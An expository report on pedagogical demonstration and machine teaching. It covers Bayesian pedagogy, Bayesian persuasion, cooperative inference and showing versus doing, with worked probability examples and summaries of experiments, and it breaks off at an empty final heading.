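# Pedagogical demonstration and machine teaching: how a teacher shapes a learner's beliefs, and how teaching differs from manipulation

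## How chosen evidence changes what a learner believes

Pedagogical demonstration means choosing actions or examples to teach an observer something in particular, as when an adult ties a shoelace slowly in front of a child. In machine teaching, the counterpart in computer science, someone knows what model a learning algorithm should produce and looks for training data that will lead the algorithm to it. In both cases, a teacher controls what a learner sees, and the learner revises its beliefs in response. Cognitive scientists, computer scientists and economists have each built mathematical models of the teacher's choice. Economists call the teacher a "sender" and the learner a "receiver", and "sender" is the better word when the agent choosing the evidence may have different goals from the learner.

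### A toy with one function or two

All these models rest on a little probability theory, which a made-up example can introduce. A toy has either one working function, A, or two, A and B. These two possibilities are the learner's hypotheses. Before seeing any evidence, the learner gives each a probability of 1/2, and these starting probabilities are its prior. A demonstrator who knows the toy then shows either A alone or both functions. The demonstrator has this choice only when the toy has two functions, and the rule for making it, which may be random, is called the selection rule.

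Suppose the learner sees A alone. How far its beliefs should move depends on the likelihood of each hypothesis, meaning the probability of seeing exactly this evidence if that hypothesis were true. For the one-function toy the likelihood is 1. For the two-function toy the learner has to assume something about the demonstrator, and the simplest assumption is a coin flip: a two-function toy is as likely to produce a showing of A alone as a showing of both, so the likelihood is 1/2. Bayes' theorem then tells the learner to multiply each prior by its likelihood and divide by the total:

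P(one function, given A alone) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

That leaves 1/3 for two functions. The revised probabilities are called the posterior. A learner that reasons this way is called a naive learner because it treats the demonstration as if nobody had chosen it for the learner.

This result depends heavily on the coin flip. If the demonstrator shows A alone with probability q when the toy has two functions, the posterior for one function is 1/(1 + q). At q = 1 the learner stays at 1/2, because it would have seen A alone in any case. At q = 0 it becomes certain. Shafto, Goodman and Frank (2012), in *Learning from others*, work through a similar toy and get a posterior of 1/2 for each possibility when the learner assumes random evidence, because they treat a demonstration of one function as equally probable whether the toy has one function or two. Their learner and the one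 above see the same thing and start from equal odds on one function and two, so they differ only in what they assume about how the evidence came about.

### Where the learner thinks the evidence came from

A learner can assume that evidence turned up at random, that it is a by-product of someone doing a task, or that someone chose it because they wanted the learner to know. Shafto and colleagues illustrate the difference with a newcomer to Paris looking for good coffee. She sees an obvious tourist buy a cup at one café and learns next to nothing, since he probably walked in by chance. At a second café, she sees a purchase by a neighbour who knows the area but may just have been in a hurry. At a third, another neighbour buys a cup, catches her eye and nods at it, and only this nod gives her a strong reason to go in.

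The same paper quantifies the contrast using a box with two buttons and a light. Bob presses both buttons at once and the light comes on. The light might be controlled by the left button, by the right button, or only by both together, and the learner at first considers these equally likely.

- If Bob acted at random, the learner is no wiser, and each possibility has probability 1/3.
- If Bob knows the box and merely wants light, pressing both was his only option in the case where it takes both. Had one button been enough, he could have pressed just that one, so he would have pressed both only half the time. The probability that it takes both rises to 1/2.
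- If Bob is teaching, he has a further reason to press a single button whenever a single button is enough, because that would leave the learner in no doubt. The probability that it takes both rises to about 2/3 after one round of such reasoning, and to certainty if teacher and learner keep reasoning about each other.

Knowing what someone wants does not always help a learner. A person who pulls a knob on a toy because he likes the squeak has no reason to show what else the toy does, so the learner is as uncertain about a second function as it would be after a random pull. Not being shown a second function becomes evidence that there is none only if the learner believes the person is teaching. In this report, a trusting learner is one that assumes it is being taught and draws stronger conclusions as a result.

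People seem to distinguish these cases. Goodman, Baker and Tenenbaum (2009) ran a version of the button problem with adults. Those who learned that the person knew the device and wanted the light on concluded that it took both buttons, while those who learned that the person did not know the device were unsure. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, also cite an experiment by Xu and Denison in which infants were surprised when a blindfolded person drew improbable balls from a bin, and much less surprised when the person could see into it. This is good evidence that even infants care whether somebody was able to choose, but it does not establish that they work out anything like the fractions above.

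A learner can also learn far more from chosen examples than from typical ones. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compare {2, 2, 2} with {2, 18, 202} as examples of "even numbers". If you draw three numbers at random from the 101 even numbers between 1 and 202, putting each back before the next draw, the sequences 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 each have a probability of about one in a million. If order doesn't matter, the varied set is six times as probable, because its members can come up in six orders. Yet a learner who sees 2 three times will probably settle on "the number 2", which would have produced that sequence every time. The varied set rules out that idea, along with "powers of two" and "numbers below 100".

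Three even numbers do not exclude "any whole number up to 202". A naive learner still has some reason to prefer "even numbers", because random draws from the larger set would have been only one eighth as likely to produce these three. That preference depends on how the learner thinks the examples were sampled. Shafto and colleagues distinguish strong sampling, in which the examples are drawn from inside the concept, from weak sampling, in which someone picks items from everything there is and then labels each as inside or outside. Under weak sampling, the three numbers do not change the relative probability of "even numbers" and "any whole number". A learner who trusts the teacher can favor "even numbers" more strongly than either kind of random sampling would justify, since a teacher who had "any whole number" in mind would surely have included an odd one.

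### Tasks, rewards and hidden knowledge

Much of what people teach is how to do something, and models of this teaching require a description of the task, which a Markov decision process (MDP) provides. An MDP lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the transitions (which state follows each action) and the rewards, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A solution to an MDP is a policy, which assigns each state either an action or a probability for each possible action.

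The MDP's reward function defines the task's goal by assigning a number to each state. For a cook preparing chicken, it might penalize every state in which raw meat has touched the salad. An observer can see the cook's movements but has to infer the penalty.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Bayesian IRL uses the same arithmetic as the toy example, with reward functions as the hypotheses and the sequence of states and actions as the evidence. The likelihoods usually come from assuming that the demonstrator mostly takes the most rewarding actions, with occasional lapses. As Ho and colleagues point out, this describes someone doing the task without thinking about an audience, so a standard IRL observer is a naive learner. The assumption doesn't cover a cook who washes her hands with exaggerated care to make a point about raw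 chicken.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the whole state. It uses observations to estimate the probability of each possible state and plans with those probabilities, sometimes taking an action mainly to gain information. For a teacher, the hidden part is what the learner knows or how it learns. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple case in which the teacher does not know one setting of the learner's algorithm. Between lessons, the teacher asks the learner for a prediction and uses it to revise its estimate of the setting.

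### Three lines of work

Computer scientists began to measure the difficulty of teaching in the early 1990s. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) defined the teaching dimension of a class of concepts as the number of labelled examples a teacher needs to single out the hardest concept in the class. Shinohara and Miyano independently proposed a closely related notion. The learner in this work only rules out concepts that conflict with an example. Goldman and Kearns wanted to prevent teacher and learner from agreeing on a secret code, but such a learner could watch a thousand demonstrations of A alone and still not know that the toy has one function, because a two-function toy is consistent with all of them. Later theorists let the learner expect help while still forbidding codes, and questions about those schemes have stayed open for years. In a preprint, *The No-Clash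 Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, Liu and Li (2026) claim to have settled one of them by bounding the number of examples a teacher needs in terms of the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many random examples are needed to learn a class of concepts. A more applied branch designs training data for particular algorithms, and *The Computational Complexity of Positive Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (2025) lists robotics, education and trustworthy AI among its uses. In most of the settings that Zhu and colleagues survey, the learner does not know that it is being taught.

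Bayesian pedagogy began with the puzzle of how children learn so much from very few examples. *Learning from others*, by Shafto and colleagues, traces part of the puzzle to pessimistic assumptions about evidence. Gold proved in 1967 that a learner cannot identify a language from a broad enough class when an adversary selects the sentences it hears. In 1969 Horning found the problem considerably easier when the sentences are random. A helpful teacher should make it easier still. In 2008 Shafto and Goodman built a model of such teaching, in which the teacher picks evidence in proportion to how much it raises the learner's belief in the truth, and the learner knows this and takes it into account when interpreting the evidence. In 2014 they and Griffiths tested the model in three experiments, on rules, prototypes and causal structures, and reported good fits in all of them. Ho and colleagues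 extended it from examples to demonstrations of a task. By 2026 researchers were fitting models of this family to the teaching choices of language models, as in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*

Economists approached the subject from the sender's side. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether a sender can gain by choosing what a receiver finds out, even when the receiver updates correctly and knows the sender's goal. The sender often can, if it commits in advance to a public rule for revealing information and cannot hide or distort the result. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) traces the central mathematical technique to earlier work by Aumann and Maschler on repeated games, a debt that Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge. Their paper gave rise to the field of information design, which now covers games with many players as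 well as single receivers. The field's theory is much more developed than its evidence, and *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes the empirical literature outside the laboratory as quite sparse. Some recent work also relaxes the assumption that the receiver is perfectly rational. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) compares sophisticated readers, who account for how the evidence was selected, with naive readers, who do not, like the learner who took the toy demonstration for a coin flip.

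### A rule that serves any target

This mathematics does not require the target to be true. In data poisoning, an attacker alters training data so that a system learns what the attacker wants. Zhu and colleagues class this as a special case of machine teaching, because the attacker solves the same kind of optimisation problem as a teacher. In *Reasoning in teaching and misleading situations*, Warner, Stoess and Shafto (2011) turned the teacher in a psychological model into a misleader by changing the sign of one number, and the misleader still showed only true evidence.

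Suppose the toy has two functions, but the demonstrator sells a rival product and wants the learner to think it has only one. He shows only function A, which works. The naive learner's probability for the false hypothesis, that the toy has one function, rises from 1/2 to 2/3. It would have risen by the same amount if an honest teacher had shown a toy that really had one function, because the two demonstrations look the same.

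## How a teacher picks examples and a learner reads them

The naive learner stops at 2/3 because it assumes that someone demonstrating a two-function toy is equally likely to show either function. A learner that knows it has a teacher can infer more, but it needs a model of how teachers choose examples. Bayesian pedagogy provides this model as two equations, one for the teacher and one for the learner, each defined in terms of the other.

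### The two equations

In their 2014 paper, Shafto and colleagues give the teacher's selection rule as

T(d | h) ∝ L(h | d)^α

Here h is the true hypothesis, d is a piece of evidence that the teacher could show, and ∝ means "in proportion to". T(d | h) is the probability that the teacher shows d when h is true, and L(h | d) is the learner's belief in h after seeing d. The teacher works out how strongly the learner would believe the truth after each possible d, raises those numbers to the power α, and picks at random with the resulting weights. The learner applies Bayes' theorem, with the teacher's rule as the likelihood:

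L(h | d) = T(d | h) P(h) / Σ T(d | h′) P(h′)

P(h) is the prior, and the sum runs over every hypothesis h′.

The number α sets how strongly the teacher favors evidence that helps the learner. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among all the evidence that fits the truth, so random sampling is a special case of the model. At α = 1, if one piece of evidence would leave the learner twice as confident in the truth as another, the teacher is twice as likely to show it. As α grows, the teacher comes closer to showing only the evidence that works best. A negative α produces the misleader that Warner and colleagues studied. Always showing the best evidence is best only if the teacher is right about the learner's prior and reasoning. Shafto and colleagues prefer the softer rule because it works better when the teacher is slightly wrong about these, and they hold α at 1 in all their results.

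The teacher's and learner's equations depend on each other, so neither can be solved alone. One method is to start with a naive learner, find the teacher's best response to it, update the learner on that response, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. Shafto and colleagues do not claim that people do this in their heads. The equations describe the final result, and some simpler mental process might produce the same one.

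### The toy, round by round

This calculation uses α = 1 and equal priors for a toy with one function or two. A teacher whose toy has one function can only show A. A teacher whose toy has two can show A alone, after which a naive learner assigns probability 1/3 to two functions, or show both, after which the learner is certain there are two. These probabilities are the teacher's weights, so this teacher shows A alone with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 1/4. A learner that expects this and sees A alone assigns probability 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5 to the toy having one function.

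| Rounds of reasoning | Probability that a two-function toy yields "A alone" | Belief in one function after "A alone" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive learner) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/9 |

The belief tends to 1, though slowly: after ten rounds it is 22/23.

With each round, leaving B out becomes stronger evidence that there is no B, because the learner expects a teacher to show B whenever there is one. If a teacher with a two-function toy leaves B out, the learner now assigns the truth a probability of only 1/5, down from 1/3. The teacher therefore leaves B out even less often, which strengthens the learner's inference in the next round.

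How certain the learner ends up depends on α and on the prior. At α = 2, the probability the learner gives "one function" after seeing A alone rises from 2/3 to 10/11 to 122/123. At α = 1/2, it climbs only to 3/4 and stays there, because a teacher who tries this little will leave B out of a third of its lessons on two-function toys however long they both reason. The prior can matter more. Suppose the learner initially believes that nine toys in ten have two functions. Seeing A alone will not weaken that belief much, so a teacher with a two-function toy has little need to show B. With α = 1, the recursion ends with this teacher showing A alone 4/9 of the time and the learner giving "one function" a probability of 1/5 after seeing A alone. A naive learner with the same prior would have given it almost as high a probability, 2/11.

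The equations can also have several solutions. For example, a demonstrator might be able to press only A, but with either hand. Teacher and learner could take a left-handed press to mean one function and a right-handed press to mean two, or the reverse, and either convention would satisfy both equations. This is the kind of secret code that Goldman and Kearns wanted to keep out of their theory. Shafto and colleagues pick one solution by starting the recursion from random sampling. If the choice of hand starts out random, it stays random, so no code appears.

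### What people chose and what they inferred

In each of Shafto and colleagues' three experiments, which involved no face-to-face teaching, some participants chose examples for an imagined learner, and some worked out a concept from examples that a teacher had supposedly chosen.

In the rectangle game, the concept is a rectangle hidden on a board, and the teacher marks points as inside or outside it. In a smaller version, the concept is a segment of a line with three positions. If the segment covers all three, the teacher can choose from three pairs of inside points. The two end points fit only that segment, whereas a pair of neighbours also fits a shorter one. The model predicts that after one round of reasoning, the teacher picks the end points half the time instead of a third of the time. On a board, the same reasoning makes the teacher more likely to mark inside points at opposite corners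 and outside points just beyond the edge.

Of the 73 students, 18 taught first and then learned, 26 only learned from a supposed teacher, and 29 learned from points they had picked themselves. Teachers chose points much as the model predicts. Adjusted for area, 87% of their inside points lay in the corners and 97% of their outside points lay in the band nearest the edge, whereas random sampling would have spread both evenly. Learners who saw two inside points and believed a teacher had chosen them drew rectangles with the points near the corners, but learners who had picked their own points did not. These two groups also saw different points, so the difference in their rectangles may not be due only to who chose the points.

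The experiment on prototypes avoids this problem. Shafto and colleagues made 27 cards showing lines with lengths clustered around 14.5 mm. They asked 28 students to choose three cards that would teach someone the spread of lengths. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line, as the model predicts, whereas random sampling would mostly have produced three medium ones. The model fitted the students' choices far better than random sampling did (χ² = 69, p < .001).

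Another 84 people then saw three cards and rated how likely new lines were to belong to the category. Some saw cards a teacher had chosen and others saw random ones, and the experimenters separately varied what they told people about how the cards were chosen. Participants who thought a teacher had chosen the cards generalized less widely, whichever cards they saw. This is the paper's best evidence that believing a teacher chose the examples leads learners to draw stronger conclusions, because it compares identical cards under two descriptions.

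The last experiment, with 86 students, used sets of three variables that could switch one another on. In a causal chain, the first variable switches on the second, which switches on the third. In a common cause, one variable switches on both of the others, and in a common effect, either of two variables can switch on the third. Teachers chose two variables to switch on in front of a learner, and the frequencies of their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.97, though each correlation is based on only six possible pairs.

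Learners in this experiment saw evidence that fitted two structures equally well. For example, if someone switches on the same variable twice and all three variables come on each time, the structure could be a common cause or a chain. But a teacher with a chain in mind would have used the second turn to show that the middle variable switches on only the last one, so a learner who trusts the teacher should lean towards the common cause. Random sampling gives no reason to lean either way. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the evidence leaned as predicted in both ambiguous cases. Shafto and colleagues report none of the predicted effects in the control group, but in one of those cases the controls leaned the same way to a statistically significant degree. When they compared the sizes of the effects, the difference from the controls was clear for learners who had taught first (p < .01)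 and borderline for those who had not (p = .054).

People who had not taught first also showed only two of the three predicted effects with rectangles and two of the four with causal structures, while those who had taught first showed all of them. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember examples for each concept and can recall them later instead of working through the recursion. If that is right, the model describes learners with teaching experience better than learners without it. The evidence that people choose helpful examples is therefore stronger than the evidence that they read examples as a trusting learner should.

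Whether an example helps also depends on what the learner can perceive. Avrahami and colleagues found in 1997 that people teaching the boundary between two sets of similar-looking shapes avoided examples near it, the opposite of what the rectangle teachers did with outside points. When Shafto and colleagues assumed in their model that the learner sees imperfectly, the model's examples were also away from the boundary.

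### When the recursion reaches certainty

The toy example is a small case of a general calculation on a table. The rows are the possible evidence, the columns are the hypotheses, and each cell holds the probability of that evidence under that hypothesis. In the example, the row for "A alone" is 1, 1/2 and the row for "both" is 0, 1/2. With even priors and α = 1, the learner's step rescales each row to sum to 1, and the teacher's step does the same to each column. Mathematicians call this alternation Sinkhorn scaling. In 1967, Sinkhorn and Knopp worked out when it converges.

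Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, used that result to ask when cooperation works. They measure success with the cooperative index, the probability, averaged over hypotheses, that the learner infers the teacher's intended hypothesis once the recursion has converged. In the toy example, the same average is 2/3 before the first round, then rises to 4/5 and 6/7 and tends to 1.

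For square tables, they prove that the recursion converges whenever every hypothesis can be paired with its own piece of evidence using only nonzero cells. The index reaches 1 exactly when there is only one such pairing, or equivalently, when reordering the rows and columns can make every cell on one side of the diagonal zero. The toy example has only one pairing because a one-function toy can only produce "A alone", which leaves "both" for the two-function toy.

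The teaching dimension is infinite for the toy example because its learner only discards hypotheses that contradict the demonstrations, but at the end of the recursion one demonstration is enough.

Perfect teaching therefore depends on the learner assigning zero probability to some observations, and real learners may not do so. Suppose the learner thinks that a one-function toy will seem to do two things one time in a hundred. The zero becomes 0.01, a second pairing becomes possible, and the learner's belief after "A alone" now stops at about 0.91. Yang and colleagues found the same limit when they fitted straight lines and curves to noisy data. They could reach an index of 1 at every signal strength only when the learner assumed that errors beyond a certain size were impossible.

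In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) extended the theory to uneven priors by treating teaching as a transport problem, like Monge's 1781 question of how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. Here the pile is the probability assigned to the hypotheses, and a transport plan distributes it over pieces of evidence. The penalty for sending a hypothesis to some evidence is high if the learner would still doubt the hypothesis after seeing it, or if the evidence is hard to show. A further term rewards plans that spread their choices, and a larger λ makes that spread matter less. λ resembles α, but it acts once on the starting table rather than at every round.

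Sinkhorn scaling finds the optimal plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of the table. This leaves certain ratios in the table unchanged, and those ratios determine the final result, so the teacher and learner need not agree on how many rounds ahead each is thinking.

The same framework covers the rational speech act model, which linguists use to explain how listeners infer more than a sentence's literal meaning. The model begins with a literal listener, adds a speaker who chooses words to inform that listener, then adds a listener who reasons about the speaker. Utterances replace evidence and states of the world replace hypotheses, so Wang and colleagues class the model as one or two rounds of the same recursion. If someone looks at three apples and says that some are red, the listener infers that not all are, much as the learner infers that there is no B. Both the short recursion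 and the full one reproduce this inference when fitted to data that Goodman and Stuhlmüller collected in 2013.

If "two" literally means "at least two", the full recursion turns it into "exactly two" and the index is 1, while the short version reaches only 0.5. Shafto and colleagues still see a difference between teaching and speech. Their model concerns general concepts and examples that carry meaning of their own, while the speech models mostly concern particular facts and words whose meaning is set by convention.

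### When teacher and learner disagree a little

All of these results assume common ground, meaning that teacher and learner share the table and know each other's priors. No two people meet that condition exactly, but Wang and colleagues prove that the end point of the recursion is continuous in the table and in the priors, so the error caused by a mismatch shrinks to zero as the mismatch does. In the toy example, suppose the teacher believes the learner starts at 1/2 for "one function" when the learner actually starts at 0.45. The teacher expects one showing of A to make the learner certain, but the learner reaches only 0.9.

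Continuity does not limit how fast the damage grows, however. Changing that single zero in the toy's table to 0.01 lowered belief by nine percentage points. If the teacher assumes even odds while the learner thinks nine toys in ten have two functions, the teacher expects the learner to become certain, but the learner ends with a belief of only 1/5.

In simulations with 100-by-100 tables, Wang and colleagues altered 3% of the cells for one party only. Communication suffered less under the full recursion than when both parties stopped after one round. They also derived a formula that lets the parties approximately correct a plan after noticing a mismatch, without starting again.

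Disagreements between teacher and learner do more harm when the teacher is more determined. In the example of the demonstrator who can press A with either hand, suppose the teacher's table slightly favours the left hand for one function, 55 to 45, while the learner's favours the right by the same margin. At λ = 1 the learner is right 49.5% of the time, hardly worse than guessing. This falls to 21% at λ = 10, and at λ = 40 the learner is almost always wrong. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that two parties whose tables favour different pairings end up completely mismatched as λ grows. This supports the soft rule preferred in the 2014 paper.

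### Lessons that come one after another

Most teaching takes more than one example. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, by Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020), the teacher and learner redo the scaling before every example, using the learner's latest beliefs as its new prior. The paper proves that the learner's belief in the truth converges to 1 if its initial prior gave the truth some probability. The proof requires that every piece of evidence have some probability under every hypothesis, that there be at least as many pieces of evidence as hypotheses, and that no two hypotheses have the same pattern of probabilities across the evidence. The teacher and learner must also use the same table, up to a rescaling of its rows and columns, and the teacher must know the learner's initial prior.

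Ordinary Bayesian learning from random examples also converges, so any advantage of cooperation has to come from speed. In the simulations, cooperative learning converged faster on average for every table size. For square tables with more than 17 rows, it was faster on all 100 million random tables that the team drew at each size.

Here, a wrong guess about the learner's prior has a stranger effect than in a single lesson, because an honest teacher can leave a trusting learner convinced of a falsehood. The teacher tracks what it thinks the learner believes. Once it thinks the learner has the answer, its rule no longer favours any example over another, so it picks at random. The learner is still undecided and treats those choices as deliberate. Wang and colleagues prove that such a learner will become certain of something anyway, and that the probability of its settling on any given hypothesis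 equals its current belief in that hypothesis.

How often this happens is a matter of conjecture. Simulations with three and four hypotheses suggest that, if the learner's prior is within a distance ε of what the teacher assumes, the learner will reach the truth with probability at least 1 − ε/p, where p is the prior the teacher thinks the learner gives to the truth. If p is 1/2, a mismatch of 0.05 would make at most one lesson in ten fail. If p is 1/10, up to half could fail, so the bound is weakest for truths that the teacher expects the learner to find surprising. For mismatched tables there are only simulations, in which success fell slowly for some kinds of error and quickly for others.

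### What teachers know that the model leaves out

How a learner takes in an example may be the hardest part of common ground to write down. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 151 people to teach with a necklace of ten beads in two colours. Each of 18 imaginary villages liked three motifs, short patterns of two or three beads, and the teacher had to convey all three with one necklace. Every necklace also fits some wrong sets of motifs. With the colours written as 0 and 1, the necklace 0000000111 contains the motifs 000, 11 and 001 but also fits 13 wrong sets. The necklace 0001100011 contains the same three motifs but fits 46 wrong sets, so a teacher who follows the model will prefer the first.

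The model, with α fitted to each person, described the teachers' choices better than random sampling from the valid necklaces. Its predicted choices were also simpler than random ones, although nothing in the model rewards simplicity. The teachers' shift towards simplicity was more than twice the model's, on a standard measure of how compactly a computer program could describe each necklace. Adding a penalty for complexity to the model did not eliminate this difference, and a model based only on a preference for simplicity, with no reasoning about the learner, fitted worse than the standard model.

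Reading order explained more of the teachers' choices. To teach 00, 100 and 101, people tended to make 0010010100, where the three motifs follow one another from the left with nothing in between. The model ranked 1000000101 higher, where they do not. Ham and colleagues got the best fit when they combined the model with a preference for motifs laid out from left to right. That preference alone fit worse. Teachers apparently expected learners to read a necklace like a line of text. The standard model does not include this expectation, since it treats every way of splitting up a necklace as equally natural.

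Learners benefited from whatever the teachers knew. Ham and colleagues showed necklaces to 295 new participants without saying whether people or a model had made them. Learners identified more motifs from the pedagogical model's necklaces than from random ones, and the most from necklaces made by people. When learners had to make new necklaces, the human examples gave them a reliable advantage over random ones, but the pedagogical model's examples did not.

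Even so, learners recovered only about one motif in three. A simulated learner that assumed the necklaces were picked at random did slightly better, so the experiment provides no evidence that people gained anything by reasoning about why their teacher picked a particular necklace. They may have tried to reason this way but made mistakes, whereas the simulation could weigh all 220 possible sets of motifs without error. The benefit that Ham and colleagues measured came from the teacher's choice of example.

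## Showing a task instead of just doing it

For Ham and colleagues' teachers, a necklace was useful only for what it showed a learner. But a task that someone demonstrates usually has a purpose besides teaching. A father who shows his daughter how to tie her shoes also wants her shoes tied. To learn from him, she has to work out which of his movements help tie the knot and which are meant to teach her. In 2016, Ho and colleagues modelled this with three probability distributions, which they call doing, observing and showing.

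### From doing to showing

Doing means pursuing the task with no thought for an audience. The model starts from action values: Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that someone can expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The person then chooses by a softmax rule,

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / τ)

in which R is the reward function and τ measures carelessness. When τ is close to zero, the person nearly always takes the best action, and when it is very large, every action is about equally likely. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate actions gives the probability of a trajectory, which is the whole sequence of states and actions.

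Observing runs this backwards: the observer is a standard IRL learner that starts from equal priors. Showing then reuses the teacher's rule from Bayesian pedagogy, with a trajectory j as the evidence:

P_show(j | R) ∝ P_observe(R | j)^α

The demonstrator favours trajectories from which the observer would infer the right reward function. The reasoning stops after one round because the observer still thinks it is watching someone just doing the task. The demonstrator also picks only one trajectory. Choosing a set of trajectories to identify a reward function is a separate problem.

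Ho and colleagues prove, for a grid three squares wide and two high, that the rule breaks a tie between two equally short routes. The start is in the middle of the bottom row, and the two possible goals are X in the top left corner and Y in the top right. X can be reached in two steps, by going left and then up or up and then left. To keep the numbers simple, this example replaces the softmax with a doer that has four moves at every square, makes each wrong move (including walking into a wall) with probability 0.1, and splits the remaining probability evenly among the right moves. A doer heading for X takes each route with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. A doer heading for Y goes up and then left with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, which takes one mistake, and left and then up with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which takes two. The observer therefore gives X a probability of 0.28/0.32 = 7/8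 after "up, left" and 0.28/0.29 = 28/29 after "left, up".

At α = 1 this hardly affects the demonstrator. Among the four two-step trajectories that reach a goal, it chooses "left, up" 48% of the time and "up, left" 44%. At α = 10 it chooses them 73% and 27% of the time. The other 8% of demonstrations at α = 1 end at the wrong goal. They can end there because the showing rule depends only on what the observer would infer, not on the reward.

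The same omission explains the model's stranger predictions. The model doesn't penalize the demonstrator for taking a long route, so a detour over several safe tiles, or going back and forth, is worthwhile whenever it teaches the observer more. Suppose a doer passing an orange tile steps on it half the time if it is safe and a tenth of the time if it is dangerous. One visit raises the observer's probability that orange is safe from 1/2 to 5/6, and a second raises it to 25/26, provided that stepping off again is about as likely in both cases. The second visit is as strong evidence as the first because the model assumes that a doer makes a fresh choice at every step. The loops stay finite only because the model caps the length of trajectories and discards those a doer would almost never produce.

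### What people do for an audience

Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online for each of two experiments. In the first, 59 people (one person's data were lost) moved around a grid with three possible goals. The experimenters told everyone where the reward was. They paid the "doing" group for reaching it and the "showing" group according to how well a partner would do after watching. For two of the goals, the model predicts that people who are showing will favor one route. If the goal is up and to the right, for example, they should go up first, because moving right would also suit someone heading for the goal in the lower right corner. Each person attempted each of these two goals three times. On average, the showing group took the predicted route 1.82 times out of three, and the doing group took it 1.05 times (p < .001).

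The groups differed on the third goal, although the model predicts no difference there. People showing the task changed direction more than once on 0.83 of their three attempts, against 0.26 for those just doing the task (p = .03). Ho and colleagues noticed this only when they looked at the paths, and they suggest that people swerved to show that they were now heading straight for the goal. If so, people have ways of signalling that the model doesn't include.

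The second experiment used coloured tiles. White tiles were always safe and a yellow tile was the goal. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, which gave eight possible reward functions. A dangerous tile deducted two points. Participants in the showing group knew that a partner would watch them and then play on a different grid. They also knew that they would earn the partner's points as well as their own, which made the lesson a small cooperative game.

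The 29 people who were only doing the task took short routes. The 29 who were showing it visited more of the safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and looped at the borders between safe colours. They returned to a square they had already visited 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 in the other group (p < .01). They won just as many points, because extra steps took time but lost no points. The showing model fitted the showing group better. Ordinary planning fitted the other group better, even though it has only one adjustable number and the showing model has four.

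Ho and colleagues also gave the trajectories to a standard IRL algorithm that does not account for teaching. It estimates a weight for each colour, and its estimates were closer to the true weights when it learned from showing than from doing, whether people or the models had produced the trajectories. The evidence is a chart of distances between learned and true weights, with no statistical test. The researchers also barred the algorithm from giving any colour a positive weight, which ruled out the inference that someone who lingered on orange liked it.

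### Weighing the task against the lesson

A demonstrator for whom detours are free is not much like a father who is late for work. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, add the missing cost by separating two kinds of planning. Instrumental planning aims to change the world, and belief-directed planning aims to change what an observer thinks. The demonstrator now keeps track of both the state s and the observer's belief b. Every action changes both, and its value is

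Q(s, b, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ G(s, a, s′) + β (b′(w) − b(w)) + γ max Q(s′, b′, a′) ]

G is the ordinary reward, w is the truth the demonstrator wants to convey, and b(w) and b′(w) are the observer's probabilities for it before and after the action. γ is the discount factor, the sum runs over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over next actions a′. β is the value, in points, of taking the observer from no belief in the truth to certainty. When β = 0, the demonstrator is just doing the task. The belief term could also express a different aim, and the paper gives hiding one's intentions as an example.

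This limits looping. In the orange-tile example, the first visit raises the observer's belief by 0.33, the second by 0.13 and the third by 0.03. At β = 10, the value in the paper's tile simulations, those gains add about 3.3, 1.3 and 0.3 points. If each visit also delays a ten-point goal by two steps, the goal loses about one point per visit at the simulations' discount factor of 0.95, so only the first two visits add more points than they lose.

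Ho and colleagues fitted this model to coloured-tile demonstrations by 58 people. These appear to be the demonstrations from 2016, so the result is not an independent replication. The average fitted β was 5.31 for people showing the task and 2.55 for people doing it. With those values, people showing the task would visit the orange tile once, while people doing it would not visit it at all. The model did not significantly improve on instrumental planning for people doing the task (p = .15), so their β probably means little.

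In another experiment in the same paper, showing meant losing points. Eighty people crossed a grid, losing one point for each step and ten for a red tile, and earning 50 for reaching the goal. Someone stepping off a green "jumper" tile sometimes moved two squares instead of one. This happened three times in four if the round's jumpers were strong and one time in four if they were weak. The showing group had to convey to a partner whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

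People who were showing the task jumped more often, and more of their jumps risked landing on red. The risky jumps are the better evidence that people plan for an observer who reads intentions. Suppose someone just doing the task would try to jump over a red tile 90% of the time with strong jumpers and 10% of the time with weak ones. The demonstrator tries it and lands on red. If failure is three times as likely with weak jumpers, an observer who considers only the mechanics lowers its belief in "strong" from 1/2 to 1/4. An observer who also considers why anyone would try the jump takes into account that the attempt is nine times as likely with strong jumpers, and ends at 3/4. In simulations, demonstrators took extra risky jumps only when they planned for an observer who also considers the reason for the attempt.

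### What observers make of it

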